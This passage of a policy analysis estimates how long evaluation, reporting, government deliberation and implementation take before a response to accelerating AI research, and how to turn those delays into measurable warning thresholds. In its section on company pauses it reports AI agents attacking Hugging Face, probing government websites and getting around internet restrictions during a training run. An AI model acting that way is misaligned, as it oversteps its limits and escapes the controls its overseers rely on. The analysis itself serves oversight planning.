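The quarterly rows assume that the company's tests and its summaries follow unrelated schedules. If a company always tested just before writing its summary, most of the second wait would disappear, and a planner should then count the waiting time only once. The table also assumes that the summary mentions the speed-up and that the first official to read it can act on it. Both assumptions are generous under the present rules.

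For now, three months is a sensible figure to subtract for the reporting delay. It is the standard interval in all three state laws and is close to the 84 days in the Medicare case. The delay could be longer, because a company with no duty to report its pace may never do so. Even a three-month delay would cancel most of the benefit of better monitoring. If a company detects the change in four weeks but reports it in a summary three months later, the official learns of it when the pace is 3.4x, about the same as if the company had taken four months to detect the change and reported it immediately.

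## How long do governments take to decide and to act?

After a report reaches an official who can start a response, the government still needs time to decide and time to act. These delays need separate figures because a government can decide quickly but act slowly. For example, it may decide overnight and then spend two years finding auditors.

### Deciding

| Decision | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
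|---|---|---|---|
| US export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's chief executive warns officials, 11 June 2026 | Anthropic receives the letter, 12 June 2026 | 1 day |
| US financial rescue law | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | The president signs, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| US national emergency over Covid-19 | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | The president declares one, 13 March 2020 | 43 days |
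| California's SB 53 | A senator introduces the bill, 7 January 2025 | The governor signs, 29 September 2025 | 9 months |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Interim deal, 24 November 2013 | Final deal, 14 July 2015 | 20 months |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission proposes it, 21 April 2021 | The Council gives final approval, 21 May 2024 | 37 months |

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the one-day decision was the first in which the US government explicitly restricted the release of a frontier AI model. Fable 5 was the general-use version of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release without safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way around those safeguards within two days of the launch. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned this to the White House on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and spoke to the Treasury Secretary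 the same day. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. the next day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The officials could move this fast because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the department can send a company this kind of letter without formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

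But the decision probably took longer than one day. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. Officials had been dealing with Mythos since April. If deliberation began then, it lasted about two months and ended with Jassy's call.

A government that decides in a day also has little time to check whether its response is justified. This response was disputed, and outsiders can't settle who was right. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a security executive who had read Amazon's report and thought the response was far out of proportion to it. A source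 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

In 2008, 18 days was fast for a law that authorised $700 billion, especially as the House of Representatives voted down the first version, but the count starts with the collapse of a major bank. Another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had needed a rescue in March, and Treasury staff sketched a plan for recapitalising banks in April. Measured from the Bear Stearns rescue, the law took more than six months. The 43 days in 2020 overstate the delay because the government took its cheaper measures first. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency the day after the WHO did, and restrictions on travel from China followed within days.

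Ordinary lawmaking is slower, and looking at the dates of a single bill can understate how long it takes. SB 53 followed SB 1047, which the same senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Almost 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. In Europe, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to add those rules while negotiating the rest of the law. A law about accelerating AI research could easily need similar rewriting partway through.

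Governments sometimes never reach a decision. In September 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would have required developers of frontier models to report to it regularly, but it never finalised the rule, according to IFP.

### Why officials don't act on correct warnings

In 2008 and 2020, officials were responding to damage that everybody could see. A company whose research has reached 2x may not have harmed anyone, so officials warned at that level would have to act on a forecast.

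Intelligence agencies have long faced this problem. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, defines strategic warning as spotting an important change in a threat and communicating it to officials in time for them to reconsider how prepared they are. Analysts who wait for proof warn too late for action to help, but officials may dismiss a warning that has too little evidence behind it, and analysts who warn too readily get blamed for false alarms.

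This is a problem for the subtraction, which treats deliberation time as fixed. Subtracting a longer delay gives a lower threshold, where the evidence is weaker. Weaker evidence probably makes officials deliberate for longer, so the threshold has to be lower still. These adjustments may eventually settle, but a planner who uses the deliberation time from a crisis to plan for an early warning will set the threshold too high.

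Cost is one reason officials hesitate. Davis describes their aversion to expensive and unpopular countermeasures, which is hardest to overcome when leaders haven't yet focused on an issue and analysts disagree. Both conditions hold for AI acceleration. A former US intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that an official who acts on a false alarm suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across the whole system. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when the government restricted its models. An official who halted its research would have to justify the financial loss, and if the halt worked, nobody could prove that an intelligence explosion had been coming.

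Concern about competitiveness can delay even a mild measure. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of advanced models. President Trump had put off signing it because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Ambiguous evidence lets officials justify waiting. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged an attack unlikely. Davis attributes these judgements to the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, which was so widely held that analysts rarely examined it. The claim that a chip shortage will stop an intelligence explosion could become a similar unexamined assumption. It may be true, but the evidence is too thin for officials to unknowingly base a decision on it.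 After Kuwait, the CIA had analysts state the assumptions behind a judgement and the early signs that would overturn it.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their AI plans, for example when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a forecast doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. Reporting only that research has reached 2x has the same problem, so an official could do more with an estimate of how much further AI would advance if a pause began in two months instead of now.

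Competing demands on leaders' time can also delay a decision. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico, lists the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the White House cyber director and several other senior officials among those who spent a day on Fable. They could do that for an emergency, but a gradual rise in research speed would have to compete with their other work, and none of them might be responsible for it. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that no single office is responsible for the step between receiving a warning and making a decision.

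His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence publicly predicted the invasion, but governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of the weapons only after it began. The company he worked for had the same forecast and moved its people beforehand. The comparison is a little unfair, since moving staff is cheap and reversible, while sanctions can no longer deter an invasion once they have been imposed. Some of the delay may have been deliberate.

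The examples in this literature also skew towards failures. Davis acknowledges that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics count successful warnings, so nobody can say how often officials ignore a correct one. The literature gives good reasons to expect long deliberation before any harm is visible, but it contains no estimate, in months, of the delay to subtract when setting a threshold.

### Acting

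| Measure | Decision | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026, 5:21 p.m. | About 10 p.m. the same day | Under 5 hours |
| First payments to banks under the US rescue law | 3 October 2008 | 28 October 2008 | 25 days |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 | 6 months |
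| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months |
| Independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | From 2028 | About 18 months or more |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 26 months |

The fast measures used tools that already existed. The order barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, but the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it had to use the control it already had and switch the models off for all customers. Existing tools can often give a government a crude version of what it wants within hours, but a more precise version has to wait until somebody builds the tools for it.

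The five hours aren't a direct estimate of how long a research pause would take, because the order was at best a partial brake on AI R&D. Export controls govern who gets access to a technology. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that frontier models usually stay on servers in the United States while people elsewhere use them over the internet, which the rules weren't written for. The order did cover Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it didn't stop American staff from using the models for research or the company from training new ones.

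IFP thinks a government might be able to enforce domestic limits on AI R&D today without new technology, by threatening legal action. That is plausible for a complete halt to training, which a company can carry out by stopping its runs. A limit on automated research alone would be harder to police, because officials would need the company's internal records to tell banned experiments from ordinary product work.

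The effective dates in the table also understate how long governments take to act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and send in reports, so research continues at the same speed on the day they take effect. Even the EU's enforcement powers only allow officials to begin a case, which then takes more time.

### Tools that somebody has to build

Security is an intermediate case. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a small, highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, using hardware already on sale. No research breakthrough is necessary. But no commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest of RAND's security levels, so a government that ordered this protection would have to wait for it to be built. To have it ready before a particular model finished training, the government would have to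 order it well before the model existed.

Verification is much further behind. Under an international agreement to limit AI research, each side would need to check how the other uses its chips, preferably without seeing its secrets. IFP describes several methods under development. Meters outside the chips could record a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and running one. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results. The chips could report what computations they run. A trusted AI system could also examine confidential records, answer only whether the other side had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

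None of these methods is mature. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A country might disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the meters, so developers would have to test each method against people trying to cheat. IFP proposes shared hardware for such tests, prize competitions and a pilot data centre that would probably go through several versions. It doesn't say when all this would be ready, so any estimate in months is guesswork.

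Project Vela, a precedent that IFP mentions, gives some idea of how long governments take to act. The US defence research agency started the project in 1959 to detect nuclear tests. The first Vela satellites went up in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took effect. Getting them into orbit took about four years, even with Cold War funding and well-understood physics. Diplomats were negotiating for most of that time, so the delays from negotiation and development overlapped.

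Governments could sign an agreement without waiting, but they would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. IFP warns that "pacing" AI research could then become a euphemism for pausing it. Such an agreement could take effect sooner, but each side would have to give up more, which may lengthen the negotiations.

### How fast companies stop themselves

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 show how long a response can take even when no government is involved. On 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it moved to contain them. On 18 August, 29 days after the discovery, it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts) for models it was preparing to deploy. The pause may have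 begun well before the announcement, so 29 days is an upper limit on the delay. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

The second pause was quicker, at least on OpenAI's account. The Press Trust of India reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said by 25 September, at most five days later, that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The response would have taken weeks or months if counted from those incidents.

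A company has advantages over a government in responding quickly, because the people who find the problem work for the people who can stop the run, and nobody needs a new law. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could deactivate and restrict the model because, as IFP notes, it was still running on OpenAI's servers.

However, OpenAI also chose what to pause and when to resume. In both cases it was reacting to agents that had broken out of their restrictions, which is embarrassing and possibly illegal. The company wants faster research, so it may take much longer to decide that its research is moving too fast. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how quickly a developer can act than of how quickly it will decide. They suggest that a developer can stop most of its training within days of deciding to, and a government order to do the same could take effect almost as quickly if the company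 cooperated.

### Three response chains

The ranges below cover only deliberation and implementation. They are judgements based on the cases above. The low and high totals come from adding the low and high ends of the two parts.

| Response | Deliberation | Implementation | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared emergency order | 1 day to 6 weeks | 1 day to 2 weeks | A few days to 2 months |
| New regulation | 9 to 20 months | 3 to 18 months | 12 to 38 months |
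| Verified international agreement | 12 to 57 months | 6 to 7 months | 18 to 64 months |

A prepared emergency order is one that lawyers have already drafted, under a power that an official clearly holds, requiring a company to stop specified training or research. The short end of the range comes from the Fable order and the long end from the 43 days in 2020. The two weeks for implementation give officials time to check that the company has stopped. A planner should subtract the full two months, because the one-day decision followed a specific and alarming finding, and evidence of a rise in research speed probably won't be as clear or alarming. Without the preparation, even two months is optimistic. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the Fable letter was on very shaky legal ground, and an order to halt domestic research would require an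 even broader reading of the export rules. A court could suspend such an order before it had any effect.

The range for a new regulation is just under 12 months to 38 months. The low figure is the time SB 53 took from introduction to effect. The high figure adds the 20 months California took over two bills to the 18 months Illinois allows before its audits start. The range excludes the EU AI Act, which took 63 months from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models, because the Act covers everything from toys to hiring software in 27 countries and a narrow rule on AI research should be easier to pass. Anyone planning for Europe may want to include it. Legislators can also act within weeks after a catastrophe, as in 2008, but a warning threshold is meant to start the response before one.

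The range for reaching an agreement depends most on judgement. The Iran deal took 20 months to negotiate after the interim agreement, and it could rely on an established inspectorate. The talks that produced the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles took 33 months after they resumed in 1985, and inspections began about seven months after the leaders signed. The test ban took 57 months. All three took longer than the 12 months at the short end of the range, which assumes that both governments are frightened and willing to accept crude checks. If they insist on mature verification technology that nobody has built, the range has no defensible upper end.

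An interim agreement can bring partial limits into force sooner than a full one. The interim agreement with Iran froze parts of its nuclear programme within two months of being signed, long before the final text existed. A limited freeze on the largest training runs might work similarly, provided that inspectors could see enough to confirm it.

Legislation and diplomacy may also depend on an emergency order to give them time, and that order would have to last for a year or more. The Fable order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after company staff had flown to Washington and the chief executive had spent a weekend phoning officials. If a research pause came under the same pressure and ended as quickly, the company would return to its previous pace before a legislature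 held its first hearing.

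## How do the delays become a threshold that can be measured?

A planner now has a range for each delay and needs one number to subtract. Simply adding the typical lengths of the four delays usually gives too short a total, because a delay can be many times longer than typical but not much shorter.

### Adding uncertain delays

Suppose each of the four delays lasts one month with 60% probability and four months with 40% probability. The median of each delay is one month, so the medians add up to four months. But the total is four months only if all four delays last one month, which happens 13% of the time if the delays are independent.

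| Long delays | Total | Probability if independent | Probability if all share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 13% | 60% |
| 1 | 7 months | 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 months | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 13 months | 15% | 0% |
| 4 | 16 months | 3% | 40% |

With independent delays, the median total is ten months, two and a half times the sum of the medians.

The last column shows what happens if a single cause makes every delay short or every delay long. For example, a dispute over whether the measurement is right could lengthen them all, because evaluators would repeat their tests, the company's lawyers would hold back the report, officials would ask for a second opinion, and somebody would go to court. With a shared cause, the median total is only four months, but the chance of a 16-month total is 40%, compared with 3% if the delays are independent. To be in time in at least nine cases out of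 ten, a planner has to subtract 13 months if the delays are independent and 16 if they share a cause.

Adding up the bad cases can instead overestimate the total delay. For example, the waits for the next quarterly test and the next quarterly summary are each equally likely to be anything from zero to three months. Each is under 2.7 months nine times out of ten, and adding those figures gives 5.4 months. But if the two schedules are unrelated, long waits rarely coincide, and the total is under 4.7 months nine times out of ten. The medians do add up correctly here, to three months, because each wait is spread evenly around its midpoint.

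Running steps in parallel saves less time than one might expect. Suppose lawyers draft an order while officials are still deliberating, and each task takes one or four months with the same probabilities as before. The median total time falls only from five months to four, because the order has to wait for both tasks and there is a 64% chance that at least one takes four months.

When each delay has a realistic range, the simplest method is to run a simulation thousands of times, drawing a length for each delay and accounting for common causes and overlaps. The planner then picks a total delay longer than most of the simulated totals. Using the median would make the response late half the time.

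### The full calculation

On the central estimate of the growth model, a pace of M leaves 19/M months before the curve becomes vertical, and a pace of 10x leaves 1.9 months. For a response to be working by 10x, a total delay of L months has to fit between the two:

19/M = L + 1.9, so M = 19 / (L + 1.9)

For any other endpoint, the 1.9 becomes 19 divided by the endpoint's multiple. The thresholds below are calculated from the parameters of Chan and colleagues, who don't calculate any warning thresholds themselves. Each row allows two months, the upper end of the range, for a prepared emergency order.

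| Delays before the order | Total delay | 3x endpoint | 5x endpoint | 10x endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week evaluation, 72-hour report | 3 months | 2.0x | 2.8x | 3.9x |
| Four-week evaluation, three-month report | 6 months | 1.5x | 1.9x | 2.4x |
| Four-month evaluation, three-month report | 9 months | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| The same, plus a three-month safety margin | 12 months | 1.04x | 1.2x | 1.4x |

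The third row is closest to present arrangements. With a 10x endpoint, reached 17.1 months after full automation, subtracting nine months of delay puts the threshold at month 8.1, when the pace is 1.7x. The official hears about it seven months later, when the true pace is 4.9x. A report that research was going 1.7 times as fast would seem to call for only a routine response, so it should also estimate the pace on the day the official reads it.

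How the delays are added matters as much as the endpoint. In the invented example above, with a 10x endpoint, subtracting the sum of the median delays gives a threshold of 3.2x, while subtracting the median of the total delay gives 1.6x. If the delays share a cause, the amount to subtract is 16 months, which gives a threshold of 1.06x.

Nobody can reliably detect a pace of 1.04x or 1.2x, because the published estimates of ordinary software progress are uncertain by a factor of three. A planner who wants a 3x endpoint therefore has to shorten the delays to get a threshold that can be measured.

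The pace may already exceed some of these thresholds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026. According to the study, AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The company had still doubted this in August. A pace of 2x exceeds the 1.7x threshold for a nine-month delay. But the growth model starts at full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached, so 10x is probably further away than the formula's 7.6 months.

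The formula also stops working when the delay is too long. For a 10x endpoint, any delay over about 17 months puts the threshold before full automation, where the model doesn't describe the pace. The limit is about 15 months for a 5x endpoint and under 13 for 3x. New regulation takes at least 19 months, including seven for evaluation and reporting, and a verified international agreement takes at least 25. Both exceed all three limits, so they need an indicator that is already rising.

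### From months to a reading

If an indicator doubles every D months, its reading L months before the endpoint is

threshold reading = endpoint reading / 2^(L/D)

METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate for measuring the threshold because it has grown exponentially for years. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, succeeded half the time on tasks that took a skilled person about 110 minutes.

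Suppose the endpoint is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. This number is an assumption, and no study links it to a particular speed multiple. The threshold readings then depend on the doubling time used. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, though it noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Several later estimates were close to four months. The most recent, 3.6 months, is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information on METR's November update.

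| Total delay | D = 89 days | D = 3.6 months | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 237 hours | 354 hours | 420 hours | 820 hours |
| 12 months | 116 hours | 198 hours | 250 hours | 610 hours |
| 19 months (fastest regulation) | 22 hours | 52 hours | 74 hours | 305 hours |
| 25 months (fastest agreement) | 5 hours | 16 hours | 26 hours | 168 hours |

Until November, almost none of these readings would have been measurable, because METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Anterola and colleagues decided against using the time horizon for their own threshold because frontier models could already do all but a few of METR's tasks. The January task set was still current in an August copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

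METR replaced that set on 20 November, so the 16-hour ceiling no longer applies as it stood. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week. It isn't clear how far above 40 hours the new set can measure, and METR seems to expect difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of the announcement that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure".

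A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 198 hours in a little over eight months, around the end of July 2027. A government with a 12-month delay would have to begin responding then. The fastest regulation would have to begin at 52 hours, less than six weeks away, and the horizon has already passed the 16-hour threshold for the fastest agreement.

These dates assume that the doubling time stays constant, but acceleration would shorten it. If the horizon doubled every four months for six months and then every two months for the next six, the 12-month threshold would be 88 hours instead of 250. D in the formula therefore has to be the doubling time the planner expects between the threshold and the endpoint, and the historical trend is only a guide to it.

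An indicator that doubles quickly is hard to use with a long delay. A 12-month delay contains three doublings if the doubling time D is four months, but eight if D is six weeks, which puts the threshold at 1/256 of the endpoint reading. Overestimating the number of doublings by 10% lowers the threshold by about 19% in the first case and 43% in the second. By one comparison, OpenAI's spending on its own agents is doubling about every six weeks. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

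### Test results and real work

AI can have a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks without being able to do a week of a researcher's job. iXBT reports that OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate has risen from 13% to 35%. A 50% success rate therefore corresponds to tasks of about three hours or a bit less, which is less than a tenth of METR's figure. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tenfold increase takes about a year, so the choice between the two indicators can move the warning by as much as the entire delay.

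Naam argues from data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap partly to task selection, because test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research is messier.

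The workplace data also has a selection problem. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If researchers respond to a better model by trying harder tasks, the success rate will understate the improvement. Success also varies with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models, so a company could raise its average just by delegating more monitoring.

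If the endpoint is defined by the speed of research, workplace data track it more closely than benchmarks do. But CSET classes data on how companies use AI as a trailing indicator and benchmarks as a leading one, because a model has a capability before people adopt it. A planner could reasonably use METR's time horizon to decide when to start preparations, and the workplace data to decide whether to go further.

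### The share of R&D that AI leads

Anthropic's automation index comes from real work, but the doubling formula doesn't suit it because the index is a share and can't exceed 100%. It rose from about 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, which is 4.7 doublings, and two more would put it above 100%.

Two other curves fit the same pair of readings. On a straight line, the share Claude leads rises by about 4.2 percentage points a month. On an S-curve, the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the rest) double about every five weeks, and the share's growth slows near the top. The endpoint used here is 90%, the share at which research capacity could rise at most tenfold if research tasks can't replace each other.

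| Total delay | Threshold on a straight line | Threshold on an S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65% | 21% |
| 12 months | 40% | Under 1% |

With a six-month delay, the S-curve puts the threshold below the August reading, so a response should already have begun. The straight line doesn't reach its threshold until about June 2027. Two readings aren't enough to tell which curve is right, but monthly publication would probably settle it within half a year. For now the index is a poor basis for a threshold, even if every rating behind it is accurate.

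### Other ways to measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe 14 metrics drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company records. They say no single metric perfectly tracks automation or its effects, and recommend combining metrics with different weaknesses. Several of the metrics could serve as warning indicators.

| Metric | Why it could work | Problem for a threshold |
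|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Measures software progress directly | May require training extra models, and doesn't show what caused the gain |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Cheap and quick to collect | People misjudge their productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows work moving from people to AI | Priorities can change for other reasons, and staff may object to tracking |
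| Number of AI researchers | Companies already have the records | May rise until shortly before full automation |
| Computing power used for each R&D activity | Would show AI labour expanding | Companies need a common way to classify uses |

The first metric is closest to software quality in the growth model, but it would miss progress that keeps making old abilities cheaper without raising the best achievable score.

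Headcount is a misleading measure of progress towards full automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that human labour should become more valuable before full automation, because people still do the tasks that limit overall progress. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until it no longer needs them.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without them, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. The answers are still opinions, but people may think harder about losing colleagues than about estimating a percentage. The 1.7 figure also applies only to labour, and research speeds up by less if computing power is the bottleneck.

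Governments wouldn't necessarily have to publish any of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals, for figures such as the distribution of computing power. But totals could hide an acceleration at a single company. If one of five equal companies doubled its pace, the industry average would rise by only 20%.

### Looking for a break in the trend

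Anterola and colleagues measure the pace from results instead. Their preferred measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. An evaluator fits a baseline, r₀, to a company's scores over a fixed past period. The period has to be fixed because a baseline that kept including recent models would rise along with the acceleration and might never show a break. The evaluator then calculates the rate of improvement between the company's newest frontier model and an earlier one:

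r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two releases)

A company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The 5x figure comes from OpenAI's policy, and the three months is an interpretation of the policy's "several months". Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal pace for a year requires the same extra progress, since three months at 5x and twelve months at 2x both put a company one year ahead of its trend.

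Anterola and colleagues apply this method to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. Dividing that by the baseline of 16.4 gives a ratio of 2.66, which doesn't cross the threshold. They read the scores off a chart, and an error of one point in each could put the ratio between about 2.3 and 3.0.

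A threshold of 5x for three months would warn governments much too late. If the index rises in step with software progress, then under the growth model's central estimate, the three-month average reaches 5x when the true pace is 7.6x, about 18 days before the true pace reaches 10x. If half of ordinary progress comes from computing power that keeps growing at its old rate, the average doesn't reach 5x until after software progress has passed 10x.

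Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum, not an early warning. They point out that the measurement is retrospective, since the gains in a new model came before that model could help with research, and they regard the resulting caution as an advantage. A company worried about false alarms would agree, but an official facing nine months of delays needs the same procedure with a much lower threshold.

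Mythos would have triggered a threshold of 1.7x or even 2.4x in April 2026. Crossing a lower threshold is weaker evidence of acceleration, and it's hard to say whether this would have been a false alarm. The METR study from November suggests that a real acceleration may have been under way at Anthropic. But the industry as a whole shows no comparable jump. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT, which is about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

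A company could also manipulate the procedure by postponing a release to spread the same gain over more months, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company. They also suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have jumped, which would point to AI as the cause, and whether the company has suddenly used more computing power, which would point to a different cause.

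### Why one indicator isn't enough

CSET doubts that new data will settle whether AI progress accelerates, and that doubt applies to all of these measures. At its workshop in July 2025, each side could explain away the other's evidence. Those expecting a plateau pointed out that models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, and those expecting acceleration replied that better software tools would soon fix that. When those expecting acceleration cited the growing share of automated tasks, the others answered that companies were automating the tasks easiest to specify and check, so fast progress only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner. A bottleneck that hasn't appeared may not exist, or it may not have started to matter yet.

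CSET describes four patterns that AI R&D could follow, and the rise in Anthropic's index is compatible with all of them:

- Automation keeps raising productivity, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
- Automation keeps spreading, but the extra research yields too little, and capabilities level off.
- AI takes over some tasks completely, while others that it can't do limit the overall pace.
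- AI takes over existing tasks, but researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of human work.

The pace of work is a second indicator that helps narrow down the patterns. If AI leads 80% of the work and the pace hasn't changed, the second or third pattern looks more likely. If the pace has also doubled, the first and fourth remain, and CSET suggests checking whether people keep taking on new types of task. These checks can't prove what will happen next, because a bottleneck could still appear at three times the original pace.

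The most convincing evidence will probably come last. CSET arranges research skills on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas and setting strategy. Full automation requires the top rungs, but there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before it happens. There is little sign of it so far. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's researchers say that the key ideas behind its recent Astra models still came mostly from people, though one pre-training researcher credited an agent with important suggestions. CSET's workaround is to measure how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next and extrapolate, which gives earlier warning but assumes that the top rungs are no harder to reach than the lower ones.

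METR's update and Naam's essay are a recent example of the same dispute. METR found that the exponential trend in task length was continuing, while Naam took workplace data as evidence that the trend is a poor guide to real research. Both can be right about their own measurements, so an official who waits for one side to concede will be left without a threshold.

A rule can combine indicators without settling the argument. In an invented example, three indicators each have a 30% chance of missing a real acceleration and a 20% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent.

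| Rule for starting the response | Chance of missing an acceleration | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator crosses | 30% | 20% |
| Any of the three crosses | 3% | 49% |
| At least two of the three cross | 22% | 10% |

Requiring two out of three indicators reduces both kinds of error compared with using a single indicator. Accepting any one of the three catches almost every acceleration, but also raises an alarm about half the time when nothing is wrong. That could be acceptable if the alarm only starts an extra evaluation, but probably isn't if it stops a company's research.

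Real indicators would do worse than this because their errors aren't independent. A benchmark index and METR's time horizon could both overstate progress on work that is easy to check, and one unusually good model would raise both. A sensible set would include at least one capability test, one measure of the pace and one record of how the company works. The two-out-of-three rule also adds a delay, because it triggers only when a second indicator crosses its threshold. Including that delay in the evaluation delay lowers all three thresholds a little further.

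## Should planning assume the median takeoff or a fast one?

A warning threshold based on the growth model's central estimate is too high if takeoff turns out to be faster. For a 10x endpoint and a six-month delay, the threshold falls from 2.4x to 1.4x if r is 1.9 instead of 1.39. With a nine-month delay, the response would have to begin before full automation. But a government that plans for the fastest conceivable takeoff will probably restrict AI research long before it needs to. The choice depends on how likely a fast takeoff is and how much worse it is to respond late than early.

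### Two forecasts of takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate progress after full automation. They assume a company can then replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays constant. Each run draws four numbers at random from ranges they chose partly by judgement.

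| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x |
| Returns to research effort (r), allowing for limited computing power | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| How strongly the pace responds to more researchers working in parallel (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

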